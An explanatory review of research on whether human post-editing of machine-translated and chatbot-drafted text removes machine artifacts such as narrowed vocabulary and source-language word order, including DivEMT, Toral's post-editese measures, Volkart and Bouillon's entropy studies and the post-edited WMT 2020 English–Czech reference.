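# Does human post-editing remove machine artifacts from text used as training data?

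## What post-editing is and what counts as a machine artifact

In post-editing, a person revises a text that a machine has drafted. The practice developed in translation, where correcting a machine's version usually takes less time than translating from scratch, and people now do the same with chatbot drafts of essays, emails and clinical notes. Much of this text later enters the training data of language models under the label "human". How accurate that label is depends on what the editor changed.

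The translation model mBART-50 translated the English sentence "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around" into Italian as "I corsi d'acqua interni possono essere un buon tema per fondare una vacanza". A professional translator replaced the odd "per fondare" (roughly "for founding") with "su cui basare" ("on which to base") and kept everything else, including "buon tema", a word-for-word translation of "good theme". Another translator, who saw only the English, wrote "dell'entroterra" for "inland" and called the waterways "un ottimo punto di partenza" ("an excellent starting point") for planning a holiday. All three versions come from *DivEMT*, a dataset that Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) built to study how professionals edit.

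That edit is small, but translators would class it as full post-editing. ISO (2017), the international standards body, defines full post-editing as editing to obtain a product "comparable to a product obtained by human translation", and light post-editing as editing to obtain a "merely comprehensible text". The DivEMT translators were told to deliver publishable quality, so they were doing full post-editing even when they changed only three words. An editor working to the light standard might well have left "fondare" in, since a reader can guess what it means. Nunziatini and Marg (2020), writing from inside a large translation company, report in *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels* that people commonly take "light" and "full" to mean the amount of editing a draft needs, when the words refer to the quality of the finished text.

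Rico Pérez (2024), in *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines*, argues that the two levels of post-editing are no longer useful now that machine drafts are better. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, reports that the experts revising the ISO standard have kept them anyway. The German standards body DIN (2026) published the draft revision in September. It covers "non-human translation output" and has annex sections on generative AI and large language models.

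Editors tend to get the same instruction for light and full post-editing, which is to keep what they can of the machine output. Rico Pérez interprets the ISO standard as calling for editors to use as much of that output as possible at both levels. *A Comparative Study of Post-editing Guidelines* (Hu and Cadwell, 2016) compares five published proposals and finds similar advice in several of them. Under one set of rules for full post-editing, editors should leave any correct word alone and accept repetitive output; under another, they should ignore stylistic problems. Editors who leave the machine's phrasing in place are therefore often following their instructions.

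Raw machine output is the draft before anyone edits it. From-scratch text is text a person wrote or translated without seeing a machine draft. A machine artifact is a property that a text has because a machine produced the draft, and that from-scratch text lacks or shows at a different rate. An artifact need not be a mistake; "buon tema", for example, is correct Italian. Priming is the draft's influence on the editor's choices.

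People who translate from scratch also leave traces, so the baseline for translations needs to be chosen with care. Translationese refers to the features that separate translated text from text originally written in the language. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) groups these features under headings such as simplification, normalisation (a drift towards uniform, conventional phrasing) and explicitation (spelling out what the source left implicit). Post-editese refers to whatever separates post-edited machine translation from translation from scratch. An edited translation can therefore read like a translation even if the machine didn't cause it.

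### Quality properties and distributional properties

A quality property is one that a reader can judge in a single text, such as accuracy, grammaticality or fluency. Distributional properties, such as the variety of the vocabulary or how often a rare construction appears, show only across many texts.

Suppose two Italian words are equally correct translations of an English word. Translators working from scratch use the more common one 60% of the time, and the machine uses it 95% of the time. In a thousand machine drafts, the common word then appears 950 times. An editor who sees only one draft has no reason to change the word, because it is correct. Even an editor looking for machine artifacts could infer little from one occurrence, since the machine is only about 1.6 times as likely as a person to use it. To restore the human rate, editors would have to change about 350 of the 950, but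 nothing in a single text shows whether it is one of the 350.

The distinction is not always clear. Anyone who reads a long document in full can see repetition within it, and an editor who has worked through thousands of drafts from one system may learn to recognize its recurring patterns. But that knowledge comes from seeing many texts, and guidelines for accepting repetition discourage editors from using it.

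When editors do change a passage, they quickly bring back the variety of human writing. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) includes six professionals' edits of one Italian machine translation. The English source asks why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, which the machine translated as taking "un salto in più" (one more jump). One editor wrote "fanno i salti mortali" (they do somersaults), another wrote that people carry out further and superfluous steps, and a third wrote that iPhone users go to a great deal of trouble. These editors had a reason to rewrite the idiom because it was clumsy, but they have no such reason to change a phrase that is merely more common than it should be.

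### What each kind of training data needs

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. In effect it fits frequencies, so the distributional properties of the text matter a great deal. One clumsy sentence among billions does little harm, but if rare constructions are missing from the data, the model will give them too little probability.

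Supervised fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data, consisting of prompts paired with responses to imitate. The quality of each response matters much more here, because the model also copies any errors in it. The distribution of responses still matters somewhat, since a model fine-tuned on responses that all sound alike will tend to sound like them.

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Training pushes the model towards the better response and away from the other, so the difference between them has to be a real improvement. When a pair consists of a raw draft and its edited version, anything the editor left unchanged appears in both responses, so training does little to make the model more or less likely to produce it.

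Model collapse is the loss of diversity and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model-generated text. Rare words and unusual constructions tend to disappear first, because each generation of models produces them slightly less often than they appear in its training data, and the next generation learns from that output.

### How much editors change

The usual measure of editing is the edit rate, which translation researchers call HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate):

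edit rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ number of words in the edited text

Moving a word or block of words to another place is called a shift and counts as one edit. In the Italian sentence about waterways, the translator substituted "su" for "per" and "basare" for "fondare", and inserted "cui". That makes 3 edits in an edited text of 14 words, an edit rate of 21%.

Software does not always follow the formula exactly. In *Dataset Card for DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues give a Turkish example in which the translator replaced the three words for "as one example" with the single word for "for example". This counts as three edits: two deletions and one substitution. The listed rate is 20% because the program divided the edits by the 15 words of the draft. Dividing by the 13 words of the edited text would have given 23%.

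The edit rate also differs from the share of texts that an editor changed at all. *Aya Dataset* (2024), a paper on a multilingual collection of fine-tuning data, reports that editors changed similar shares of a set of machine-translated test prompts in Russian (86.5%) and French (84.5%), but the edit rate was 37.43% in Russian and 5.56% in French.

DivEMT provides the best controlled evidence of how professional translators post-edit. Sarti and colleagues hired 18 translators, three for each of six target languages: Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. The main part of the dataset covers 430 English sentences from wiki articles. For each language, the translators produced one version of every sentence from scratch, one by editing Google Translate output and one by editing mBART-50 output. They did not know that two systems were involved.

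Google's drafts needed less editing than mBART-50's in all six languages, and Ukrainian translators edited most heavily with either system. Dutch and Italian translators left roughly a quarter of Google's sentences unchanged, compared with about 3% for Ukrainian and Vietnamese translators. The later analysis by Sarti and colleagues found that editors changed 34% of mBART-50's tokens, averaged over the languages. Even with the weaker system, then, about two thirds of the machine's tokens remained unchanged in work meant for publication.

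Editors have changed even less in more recent drafts, though the texts differ, so the comparison is loose. In *QE4PE* (2025), professionals edited machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Those given no hints about likely errors changed 5% of the text in Italian and 14% in Dutch. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) also found low edit rates for abstracts in specialised fields.

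How much people edit depends heavily on who they are and what they think the job is, so a low edit rate isn't reliable evidence of a clean draft. In the 2026 study, experts in language processing had edit rates more than 10 points higher than people from the translation field, possibly because the translation group knew the guidelines and kept to them. In *QE4PE*, Italian translators who were shown highlights on suspect words edited more than twice as much as those who weren't, and whether a sentence was left unedited depended strongly on the translator.

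Editors also change text that no machine produced. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters revised human and machine translations in a blind test. They edited only 37 of the 150 segments machine-translated from German into English. For German into Italian, they edited more of the human segments than the machine ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. An edit rate includes some changes made for taste and misses artifacts that nobody noticed.

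### The share of the gap closed

To find out whether editing removes an artifact, one has to measure the artifact itself in all three kinds of text. The share of the gap closed puts the result in a single number:

share of the gap closed = (edited − raw) ÷ (from-scratch − raw)

Suppose raw drafts contain 40 different words per hundred words of text, from-scratch translations contain 50 and edited drafts contain 43. Editing has closed 3 points of a 10-point gap, or 30%. A value of 0% means that editing didn't change the score, and 100% means that edited text matches from-scratch text on this measure. The value can exceed 100% if editors overshoot, and it is negative if editing moves the text further from the from-scratch score. When raw and from-scratch text barely differ, the divisor is close to zero and the result means very little.

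The calculation is valid only if the raw text is the draft the editors worked on. If a researcher no longer has those drafts and substitutes output from a newer system that scores 45, the same edited text yields (43 − 45) ÷ (50 − 45), or −40%. Editing then seems to have done damage, but the negative result comes from the difference between the two machines. DivEMT meets the condition because it stores each draft with its edited version and a separate translation from scratch. The DivEMT paper uses the data to study effort, however, and leaves the quality of the finished translations for others to assess.

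A full answer about training data requires three comparisons. Comparing edited text with its raw draft shows what the editors changed, and comparing it with text written from scratch shows what still differs. Finding out whether the remaining difference matters to a model requires training models on raw, edited and from-scratch versions of the same material and comparing them. Most studies compare only the texts. One obstacle to training models is the amount of data needed. DivEMT has all three versions of 430 sentences per language, while mBART-50 was fine-tuned on 104,000 to 233,000 sentence pairs for each of the same six languages.

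## Post-edited machine translation compared with translation from scratch

Translation researchers have long compared post-edited text with translation from scratch, mostly by counting errors or asking people which version is better, and post-editing tends to do well. Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, hired 16 translators each for Arabic, French and German, and raters ranked the post-edited versions above those translated from scratch in all three languages. Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017), in *Translationese and Post-editese*, marked the errors in 174 Dutch translations and found no significant difference in quality between post-edited texts and those translated from scratch.

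Readers' preferences are harder to interpret. In a 2015 study by Bowker and Buitrago Ciro, Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada chose between four versions of short texts about library services. The from-scratch translation got 42% of the votes, the fully edited version 24%, the lightly edited version 25% and the raw machine output 9%. Daems and colleagues compare the 42% with the 24% and conclude that readers prefer translation from scratch. Toral adds the votes for the two edited versions, gets 49%, and concludes that readers have no clear preference.

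Errors and preferences reveal little about distributional properties. An edited translation can be accurate and pleasant to read but still use a narrower vocabulary than a translation from scratch, or follow the source language's word order more closely. Toral looked for such differences in three existing datasets. Taraxü contains news translated from German into English, English into German and Spanish into German. IWSLT contains subtitles of talks translated from English into German and French. The third, from Microsoft, contains 1,000 sentences of Chinese news translated into English. Together they give six comparisons across five translation directions, because both Taraxü and IWSLT include English into German.

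### Toral's four measures

The type-token ratio measures variety of vocabulary:

type-token ratio = number of different words ÷ total number of words

The from-scratch English translations in Taraxü scored 0.26, or 26 different words per hundred. In all six comparisons, the edited translations scored 1.2% to 4.8% lower than the from-scratch ones. Raw machine output scored lower still, by 2.9% to 10.9%. Every difference was statistically significant except the one for edited Spanish–German text.

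Another measure concerns interference, which is the source language's influence on the grammar of the translation. Toral replaced every word with its part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and built two small language models of such sequences, one from news in the source language and one from news in the target language. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A translation that keeps the source language's patterns has a fairly low perplexity under the source-language model and a fairly high one under the target-language model, so its score on this measure is low:

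perplexity difference = perplexity under the source-language model − perplexity under the target-language model

The results follow nearly the same order as those for vocabulary. The table shows how far edited and raw text fell below from-scratch translation on both measures, and what share of the gap editing closed.

| Dataset and direction | Type-token ratio, edited | Type-token ratio, raw | Gap closed | Perplexity difference, edited | Perplexity difference, raw | Gap closed |
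|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taraxü, German–English | −2.1% | −2.9% | 30% | −13.8% | −33.7% | 59% |
| Taraxü, English–German | −1.8% | −3.6% | 50% | −11.3% | −32.3% | 65% |
| Taraxü, Spanish–German | −1.3% | −5.9% | 79% | −8.6% | −20.7% | 59% |
| IWSLT, English–German | −3.9% | −10.9% | 65% | −6.3% | −18.7% | 66% |
| IWSLT, English–French | −1.2% | −6.0% | 81% | −2.0% | −11.1% | 82% |
| Microsoft, Chinese–English | −4.8% | −7.0% | not valid | −3.3% | −3.1% | not valid |

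For the vocabulary of the IWSLT English–German subtitles, the calculation is (10.93 − 3.86) ÷ 10.93, or about 65%. For Taraxü German–English it is (2.94 − 2.05) ÷ 2.94, or about 30%. The calculation isn't possible for the Microsoft data because the raw output comes from a better system than the one whose drafts the translators edited.

Toral's other two measures show no such order. Lexical density is the share of words that carry content:

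lexical density = (nouns + verbs + adjectives + adverbs) ÷ total number of words

On average, both edited and raw text were less dense than from-scratch translation, but in three of the six comparisons the edited text was further from the from-scratch score than the raw text. In Taraxü English–German, the raw output was only 0.7% below the from-scratch score and the edited text was 2.5% below. The share of the gap closed would be about −260%, mostly because the initial gap was so small.

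The length ratio compares the number of characters in each sentence and its translation:

length ratio = |length of source − length of translation| ÷ length of source

Toral expected translations from scratch to differ more in length from the source than post-edited translations do. This was true in the Taraxü data, where length ratios were 25% to 39% lower for edited text than for from-scratch text. They were about 10% lower in the Microsoft data and 3% lower in IWSLT English–German, where the difference wasn't significant. In IWSLT English–French, the edited text differed more in length from the source than the from-scratch text did.

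### Weaknesses in the three datasets

The IWSLT post-editors were professionals, but the from-scratch translations came from bilingual volunteers, who were not necessarily professionals. If professionals working from scratch had used a vocabulary 5% more varied than the volunteers', the share of the gap closed by editing for English–German would drop from 65% to 44%. If their vocabulary had been 5% less varied, editing would have closed more than the whole gap.

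The Taraxü news stories were originally in Czech. The from-scratch translators worked from the Czech, while the machines worked from German, English or Spanish versions. An English translation made from Czech won't necessarily match the length or word order of the German version. This could explain why Taraxü shows by far the largest differences in length, and it may also inflate the perplexity differences. The 30% figure for German–English vocabulary is therefore less reliable than the IWSLT figures, even though IWSLT used volunteers.

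The datasets also can't show whether full editing removes more artifacts than light editing. Taraxü and IWSLT contain lightly edited text, and only the Microsoft data is fully edited. The fully edited text has the largest remaining vocabulary gap of the six, but it also differs from the rest in language and machine translation system.

Toral also compares post-edited translations with each other, rather than with from-scratch translations, according to the type of system that produced the draft. Taraxü includes drafts from rule-based systems, which apply hand-written grammar rules, and from statistical systems, which assemble translations out of phrases counted in earlier translations. IWSLT includes statistical and neural systems. In all five comparisons between two types of system, the type with the less varied raw output also had the less varied edited output. For IWSLT English–German,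 the type-token ratio of raw neural output was 12.2% below that of from-scratch translation, and that of raw statistical output was 9.6% below. After editing, the figures were 4.2% and 3.5%. Editing shrank the difference between the systems by almost three quarters but did not eliminate it. If editors wrote what they would have written without a draft, the type of system should make no difference.

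### Evidence for priming

The best evidence that drafts influence editors comes from an experiment by Green and colleagues. Each participant translated some Wikipedia sentences from scratch and others with Google Translate's version already in the text box, which they could edit or delete. The researchers counted the edits needed to turn Google's version into each translation. In all three languages, translations were closer to Google's version when the translator had seen it. Because the sentences that came with a draft were chosen at random, the draft must have caused the difference. The edited translations still differed from both the raw output and the unaided versions.

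This doesn't establish why translators keep a machine's phrasing. They may not think of alternatives, or they may consider several and decide that the machine's is good enough. For training data the reason hardly matters, since the phrase stays in the text either way.

Farrell (2018), in *Machine Translation Markers in Post-Edited Machine Translation Output*, traced the effect to particular phrases. A machine translation marker is a rendering that appears significantly more often in post-edited text than in translation from scratch. One example is the Italian "ci sono" for "there are", which is correct but only one of many options. In a small 2018 test, three professionals translated a text containing "there are" five times, and none of them used "ci sono". Three others edited a Google translation of the same text, and each kept at least one "ci sono".

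In a larger follow-up experiment, reported in *Current evidence of post-editese*, Farrell had about 40 postgraduate students in Milan translate one short Wikipedia extract and edit DeepL's translation of another. Farrell asked for publishable quality but gave no editing guidelines. In one extract, "there are" occurs four times, and DeepL translated it as "ci sono" three times and as the more formal "vi sono" once. Students translating from scratch used other renderings, such as "si trovano" (are found) or "esistono" (exist), 43% of the time, while students editing the draft did so 11% of the time. DeepL's draft had no other renderings, so editing closed 26% of the gap between the draft and the translations from scratch. In the other extract, editors used alternatives to "persone" for "people" 7% of the time and translators 17%, so editing closed 43% of the gap.

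By counting these renderings, Farrell could distinguish post-edited texts from those translated from scratch with 70% to 75% accuracy, compared with 100% for the six texts in 2018. In both cases, Farrell chose extracts in which the phrases were frequent, which made the texts easier to tell apart. DeepL's translations had also become more varied since 2018. In a longer test text, it translated "there are" as "ci sono" half the time, down from 90% in 2018 and the same rate as the students translating from scratch. It still used only 8 different renderings, while the students used 14. Google Translate used 3. How much machine phrasing an editor has to remove therefore depends on the system and the year.

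The students spent about 38 minutes translating an extract and 20 to 23 minutes post-editing one. In the 2018 paper, Farrell argues that removing the markers of machine translation would probably take up most or all of the time that post-editing saves. So an employer who wants those savings has little reason to pay for the removal.

### A study that found no difference

Daems and colleagues looked for post-editese and didn't find it. They had professionals and students translate eight English newspaper articles of about 150 words into Dutch, both from scratch and by editing machine drafts, aiming for publishable quality in both cases. They then showed pairs of the best versions to 174 people, mostly translation students, and asked which texts were post-edited. The readers labelled 697 of 1,392 texts correctly (50%), no better than guessing.

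Software did no better. Daems and colleagues measured 55 features of every text, from average word length to the number of connectives, and trained three classifiers on 158 of the texts. On the remaining 16, the classifiers got 9, 8 and 7 right. The one that got 7 right had reached 68% accuracy on the training texts after the researchers selected its best features, so it had probably learned patterns peculiar to those texts.

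Two things help reconcile this with Toral's results. The Dutch editors' average edit rate was 52%, and 58% for the versions that the readers saw, several times the rates in the QE4PE experiment. Such heavy editing leaves much less of the draft to detect. The texts were also very short. If a 150-word article contains 100 different words, a vocabulary 3% smaller means three fewer words, a difference that ordinary variation between writers would easily hide.

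The software test was also too small to rule out much. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% would get 9 or fewer of 16 texts right in about one in six such tests. Daems and colleagues warn that they may have had too little training data. Their study is decent evidence that people can't recognise a short, heavily edited text as post-edited, but weak evidence about large collections of lightly edited texts.

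One proposed use for a working classifier was to keep post-edited texts out of machine translation training data. If the classifier is no better than chance on single articles, the filter would have to use records of how each text was produced or classify whole collections at once.

### Professional translation jobs

Most of these experiments had people translate texts for research. *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context* (Volkart and Bouillon, 2022) instead used press releases that the European Investment Bank had translated from English into French in the course of its work, some before and some after it adopted neural machine translation. Because each release was translated only once, the edited and from-scratch texts have different sources, and differences between the English originals can be mistaken for effects of editing.

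The edited French had a type-token ratio 6.1% lower than the from-scratch French, but its English source was already 4.4% less varied. The edited texts also used a narrower range of translations for 20 common adverbs on average, though the difference was not significant. The edited French was on average 37% longer than its English source, compared with 31% for from-scratch translation. Toral had expected editing to keep a translation close to the source's length. Volkart and Bouillon suggest that the bank's system may have favoured long sentences, or that editors add more than they remove.

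Their later study uses a measure that takes the source into account. Volkart and Bouillon (2024), in *Post-editors as Gatekeepers of Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, calculated how evenly translators spread their choices over the possible translations of each word:

translation entropy of a source word = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of occurrences for which translators chose a given translation, and the sum is over all the translations they used. If translators use one word 60% of the time and a synonym 40% of the time, the entropy is 0.97. If a machine uses the more common word 95% of the time and the synonym 5%, the entropy is 0.29.

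They applied this to the bank's texts, to English–French translations from a Swiss-based sports organisation and to German–French translations from an insurance company. Entropy was about 8% lower in edited text than in from-scratch text for the sports organisation and the insurer. For the bank it was only 1.5% lower, and the difference was not significant. The bank's texts come from the same data as in 2022, so the different press releases probably accounted for much of the 6% gap found then.

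Volkart and Bouillon also report that editors add a lot of variety. Raw output had an entropy 22% below that of from-scratch translation for the bank's texts and 26% below for the sports organisation's. In the sports texts, the noun "impact" had an entropy of 2.84 in from-scratch translations, 2.79 in edited ones and 0.24 in raw output. However, the organisations hadn't kept the drafts that the editors worked on, so the researchers produced the raw output themselves with DeepL in February 2024. If the editors had started from this output, editing would have closed 93% of the gap for the bank and 70% for the sports organisation. But it isn't known how varied the original drafts were, and some came from systems customised for the client. It is plausible that professional editors restore much of the variety, but these figures can't establish how much.

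The results for grammar are also mixed. Volkart and Bouillon compared the structure of each sentence with that of its translation in three ways. The deepest comparison matches whole sentence diagrams, and it showed edited text staying closer to the source than from-scratch text in all three datasets, by 2% to 7%, though the 2% for the bank was not significant. The bank's edited texts reordered words more than its from-scratch texts did, and the other two datasets showed no significant difference in reordering. DeepL's raw output had 24% to 41% less reordering than from-scratch translation. Professionals therefore seem to fix word order readily, perhaps because a sentence in the wrong order sounds odd on its own.

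### Students and drafts from GPT-5

In *Exploration des répercussions de la TA neuronale sur la langue cible*, Schumacher ran two experiments in which translation students translated the same three short English texts into French. The post-edited and from-scratch versions had about the same average sentence length and, as in the bank's press releases, nearly the same lexical density. Their vocabulary did differ, but the size of the difference depends on whether it is measured within texts or across them.

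In the first experiment, the 25 from-scratch translations together contain 954 different words. The 25 edited DeepL drafts contain 658, which is 31% fewer, although the two collections are almost the same length. When Schumacher measured variety within short stretches of text and averaged the results, the edited drafts scored only about 5% lower (0.36 against 0.38). In the second experiment, with more advanced students, the edited drafts had 29% fewer different words overall and about 5% less variety within stretches.

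The larger figure arises because several students worked on each text, and students editing the same machine draft tend to keep its words, while students translating independently make different choices. A training set with one edited version of each source text would not lose variety in quite this way, but it could still lose variety if the machine tends to use the same words across texts. The within-text figures would then understate the loss.

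The edited texts also followed the structure of the English more closely. Edited DeepL drafts had 26% fewer reorderings than translations from scratch in the first experiment and 19% fewer in the second. The professionals in Volkart and Bouillon's data did not consistently reorder less when post-editing, so experience may matter, although the texts and drafts also differed.

How thoroughly people edit seems to matter too. In *What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?*, Castilho, Resende and Mitkov (2019) note that earlier searches for post-editese had produced mixed results. They compared light and full editing of news and literary texts in Brazilian Portuguese. In a passage that Schumacher quotes, they report that fully edited texts tended to be closer than lightly edited texts to translation from scratch, and further from the machine output.

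Newer drafts come from large language models, which can vary their style on request. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation, while the other also asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure and told the model to avoid imitating English phrasing. Twelve master's students then did full post-editing, six on each draft.

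The second draft's type-token ratio was 5.6% higher than the first's before editing and 5.5% higher after. By this measure, students who started from the plainer draft did not make its vocabulary more varied, and those who started from the richer one hardly reduced its variety. But the drafts' differences in sentence structure were no longer significant after editing. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the contrast matches Volkart and Bouillon's observation that editors adjust sentence structure more than they widen vocabulary.

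The more idiomatic draft also led to worse proofreading. Two annotators had marked 31 errors in the plain draft and 24 in the idiomatic one. Students left 49% of the errors untouched in the plain draft and 71% in the idiomatic one, or about 15 and 17 errors per text, so slightly more errors remained untouched in the idiomatic draft even though it started with fewer. For example, it had dropped "European" from a phrase about horrified populations, and three of the six students didn't restore it. Scourneau and De Faria Pires suspect that the students trusted the fluent French too much. All twelve had little training in post-editing, so professionals might well catch more.

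The experiment had no from-scratch translations, so it can't show whether either edited version was as varied as human translation. It suggests that a better prompt may change the vocabulary of the finished text more than an editor does, but also make the text somewhat less accurate.

### From-scratch translation as a baseline

All these comparisons treat translation from scratch as the target, but it differs from text originally written in the language. Daems and colleagues, summarising research on these differences, known as translationese, report that readers generally can't distinguish translations from original texts but classifiers can. In one study of Italian, the classifiers relied mainly on function words (such as articles and prepositions), personal pronouns and adverbs. Some features of translationese depend strongly on the language pair.

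Toral calls post-editese "an exacerbated translationese" because post-edited text tends to show the known features of translations more strongly than translations from scratch do. An editor who removed this difference entirely would still produce text as unlike original writing as an ordinary human translation. That may be enough for training a translation system, but human translations are an imperfect source for training a language model to write natural Italian or French, and post-edited ones add machine artifacts to the usual effects of translating.

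Researchers disagree about whether to train on post-edited translations. Green and colleagues propose feeding them back into machine translation systems and expect a "virtuous cycle" in which people and machines both improve. Toral and Farrell worry that widespread post-editing will impoverish the target language. Both could be right, since post-edited translations contain corrections that a system could learn from, but also the narrow vocabulary that editors left alone. Training experiments, such as those on polished reference translations, could show which effect is stronger, but none of the studies comparing post-edited with from-scratch translations trained a translation system on either.

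## The post-edited Czech reference translations at WMT 2020

In the comparisons so far, the researchers knew which translations began as machine drafts. In 2020, the organisers of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, unknowingly accepted a post-edited machine translation for their English–Czech test set. WMT runs a contest in which many systems translate the same new texts, and software scores them by how closely they match a reference translation produced by professional translators. The 2020 instructions told translation agencies to work "from scratch" and warned that the organisers could detect post-editing and would reject it. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, worked out that the agency responsible for the English–Czech test set had post-edited anyway, and the agency then admitted it.

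The test set consists of 130 English news stories with 1,418 segments, typically sentences. The drafts came from an online translation system that WMT anonymised as ONLINE-B and also entered in the contest, so its raw output is on record. Kloudová and colleagues hired two professional translators to translate the whole test set from scratch, which gave them raw, edited and from-scratch versions of the same texts. The editing was an ordinary commercial job, and the editor didn't expect researchers to study it.

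Post-editing raised the quality of ONLINE-B's output from well below the best competing system to slightly above it. In WMT's official evaluation, called direct assessment, annotators compared each translation with the English source and scored it out of 100. They rated the post-edited reference blindly, as if it were another system's output. It scored 85.6, against 70.5 for raw ONLINE-B and 82.8 for the best competing system, CUNI-DocTransformer from Charles University in Prague.

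Kloudová and colleagues ran a second evaluation in which 18 judges scored 90 of the documents on scales from 0 to 10. The judges were professional translators, translation students and other people with excellent English. The edited text scored 2.70 points higher than ONLINE-B for fluency and 2.23 points higher for adequacy, which is how fully a translation conveys the source's meaning. The two new translations arrived too late to be included, so there is no way to calculate what share of the quality gap the editor closed.

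### The trace in the automatic scores

BLEU is an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a reference, based on how many of the translation's one- to four-word sequences also appear in the reference. It runs from 0 to 100, and a translation identical to the reference would score 100.

| Text scored | Direct assessment | BLEU against the edited reference | BLEU against the first new reference | BLEU against the second new reference |
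|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINE-B (raw) | 70.5 | 41.11 | 31.08 | 26.39 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 82.8 | 35.88 | 36.50 | 30.17 |
| Edited reference | 85.6 | – | 28.91 | 24.18 |

ONLINE-B had the highest BLEU score of any system against the edited reference, 5.2 points above CUNI-DocTransformer. It scored 5.4 points below CUNI-DocTransformer against the first new reference and 3.8 points below it against the second. The human judges also preferred CUNI-DocTransformer by a wide margin. ONLINE-B's lead therefore came from the wording it shared with the edited reference, which someone had made by editing ONLINE-B's output.

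To see which documents the agency had post-edited, Kloudová and colleagues calculated a score for each one:

detection score = BLEU of ONLINE-B − BLEU of CUNI-DocTransformer, both measured against the suspect reference

They chose CUNI-DocTransformer as the comparison system because it was the best system and, as far as they knew, was not available online when the agency was working, so it could not have supplied the drafts. The score was positive for 104 of the 130 documents. ONLINE-B had translated the three highest-scoring documents well, and the editor had made only minor changes. In the three lowest-scoring documents, they found no sign of post-editing. ONLINE-B had translated those badly, so the translator may have discarded the draft or rewritten it beyond recognition.

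A positive score for one document is weak evidence, because BLEU is unreliable on so little text (about 11 segments). It would help to know how many documents score above zero when one of the new references replaces the suspect one, but Kloudová and colleagues don't report this. The scores for the whole test set are more convincing, because the difference is positive for the suspect reference and negative for both of the others. A second version of the test, which compares the suspect reference with the new references instead of with another machine, ranked the documents similarly.

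Both versions require the raw output of the suspected system. In 2020 there were only 12 machine translations to check, but an agency could now draft with any of dozens of language models. Detection without the draft, which is how detectors for AI prose work, is harder.

### Errors that the editor kept

For firmer proof, Kloudová and colleagues read the 27 sentences with the greatest overlap between ONLINE-B and the reference. Some contained errors that a translator working only from the English would be very unlikely to make. ONLINE-B misspelled the "Endeavor" in the company name Endeavor Group Holdings as "Endeavour", and the reference has the same misspelling. Another sentence mentions an invitation to someone's mansion for a "Taco Tuesday" dinner, a custom of eating tacos. ONLINE-B's Czech could suggest that Taco Tuesday is a place near the mansion. The editor added the preposition "v"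 ("in"), which puts the dinner in a restaurant called Taco Tuesday.

A reader who sees only the Czech has little reason to doubt either sentence. Errors like these are easier to miss than clumsy grammar, which is consistent with fluency improving more than adequacy. The editor also introduced errors, for example by changing "approximately 3 billion" cubic feet to "current 3 billion" when the article gives the figure for the start of the year. The 27 sentences can't show how often errors survived overall, because Kloudová and colleagues selected them for their similarity to the draft.

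### Why the raw output was closer to the new references

In 96 of the 130 documents, the raw output resembled the new references more than the edited text did, the reverse of what we would expect if post-editing makes a machine translation more like a human one. Measured against both new references together, ONLINE-B scored 41.00 and the edited text 37.22.

Kloudová and colleagues suggest two explanations. The editor may have tried to disguise the post-editing with changes that made no difference to quality. Or the editor may have improved the draft by making it less literal, while the translators working from scratch more often chose the literal wording that a machine would also choose. The researchers think most of the edits were improvements, since the human ratings rose so much. But they also found unnecessary changes among the 27 sentences, so both explanations could be partly true.

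The other BLEU scores help explain this result. Against the second new reference, the first scored 26.43, almost the same as raw ONLINE-B at 26.39, while CUNI-DocTransformer scored 30.17. Two independent human translations therefore overlapped about as much as a human translation and the output of a mediocre machine. Machines tend to choose common wordings, and any one translator will use many of them, but two translators depart from them in different places. The share of the gap closed by post-editing is meaningless here because raw and from-scratch text differ by only 0.04 points. BLEU can show which draft an editor started from, but it is a poor measure of how human the edited text is.

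### Does the trace spoil the yardstick?

The post-edited references did not affect WMT's human ratings of the Czech translations, because the annotators worked from the English source. But the automatic scores were misleading, and a developer who relied on them would have picked ONLINE-B over a much better system.

Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016), in *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, had already measured this bias in older systems. They used news texts from the Taraxü dataset, in which professionals had separately post-edited the output of two statistical and two rule-based systems. Each system got its highest BLEU score against the edited version of its own output. When the reference came from the system that human judges ranked last, BLEU put the four systems in almost the reverse of the human order, with a correlation of −0.99, compared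 with 0.75 when the reference came from the system ranked first. Correlations over four systems are very unstable, and BLEU also did poorly with the reference translated from scratch (−0.15), although chrF, a metric that compares character sequences, reached 0.93 with it.

Popović and colleagues conclude that a post-edited reference can be safe if the draft came from a good system, preferably one outside the comparison, and that using several references is safer still. The draft for the Czech reference met neither condition, since it came from ONLINE-B, which was in the comparison and was far from the best system in it.

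They found that a system's own post-edited output was the most useful for improving that system. In a preliminary experiment with four statistical systems for translating subtitles, adjusting the systems' settings on post-edits of their own output gave BLEU scores 0.5 to 1.5 points higher on a separate test set than adjusting them on a from-scratch reference. This is a very limited kind of training, but it suggests that closeness to the draft can help train a system even where it makes a comparison unfair.

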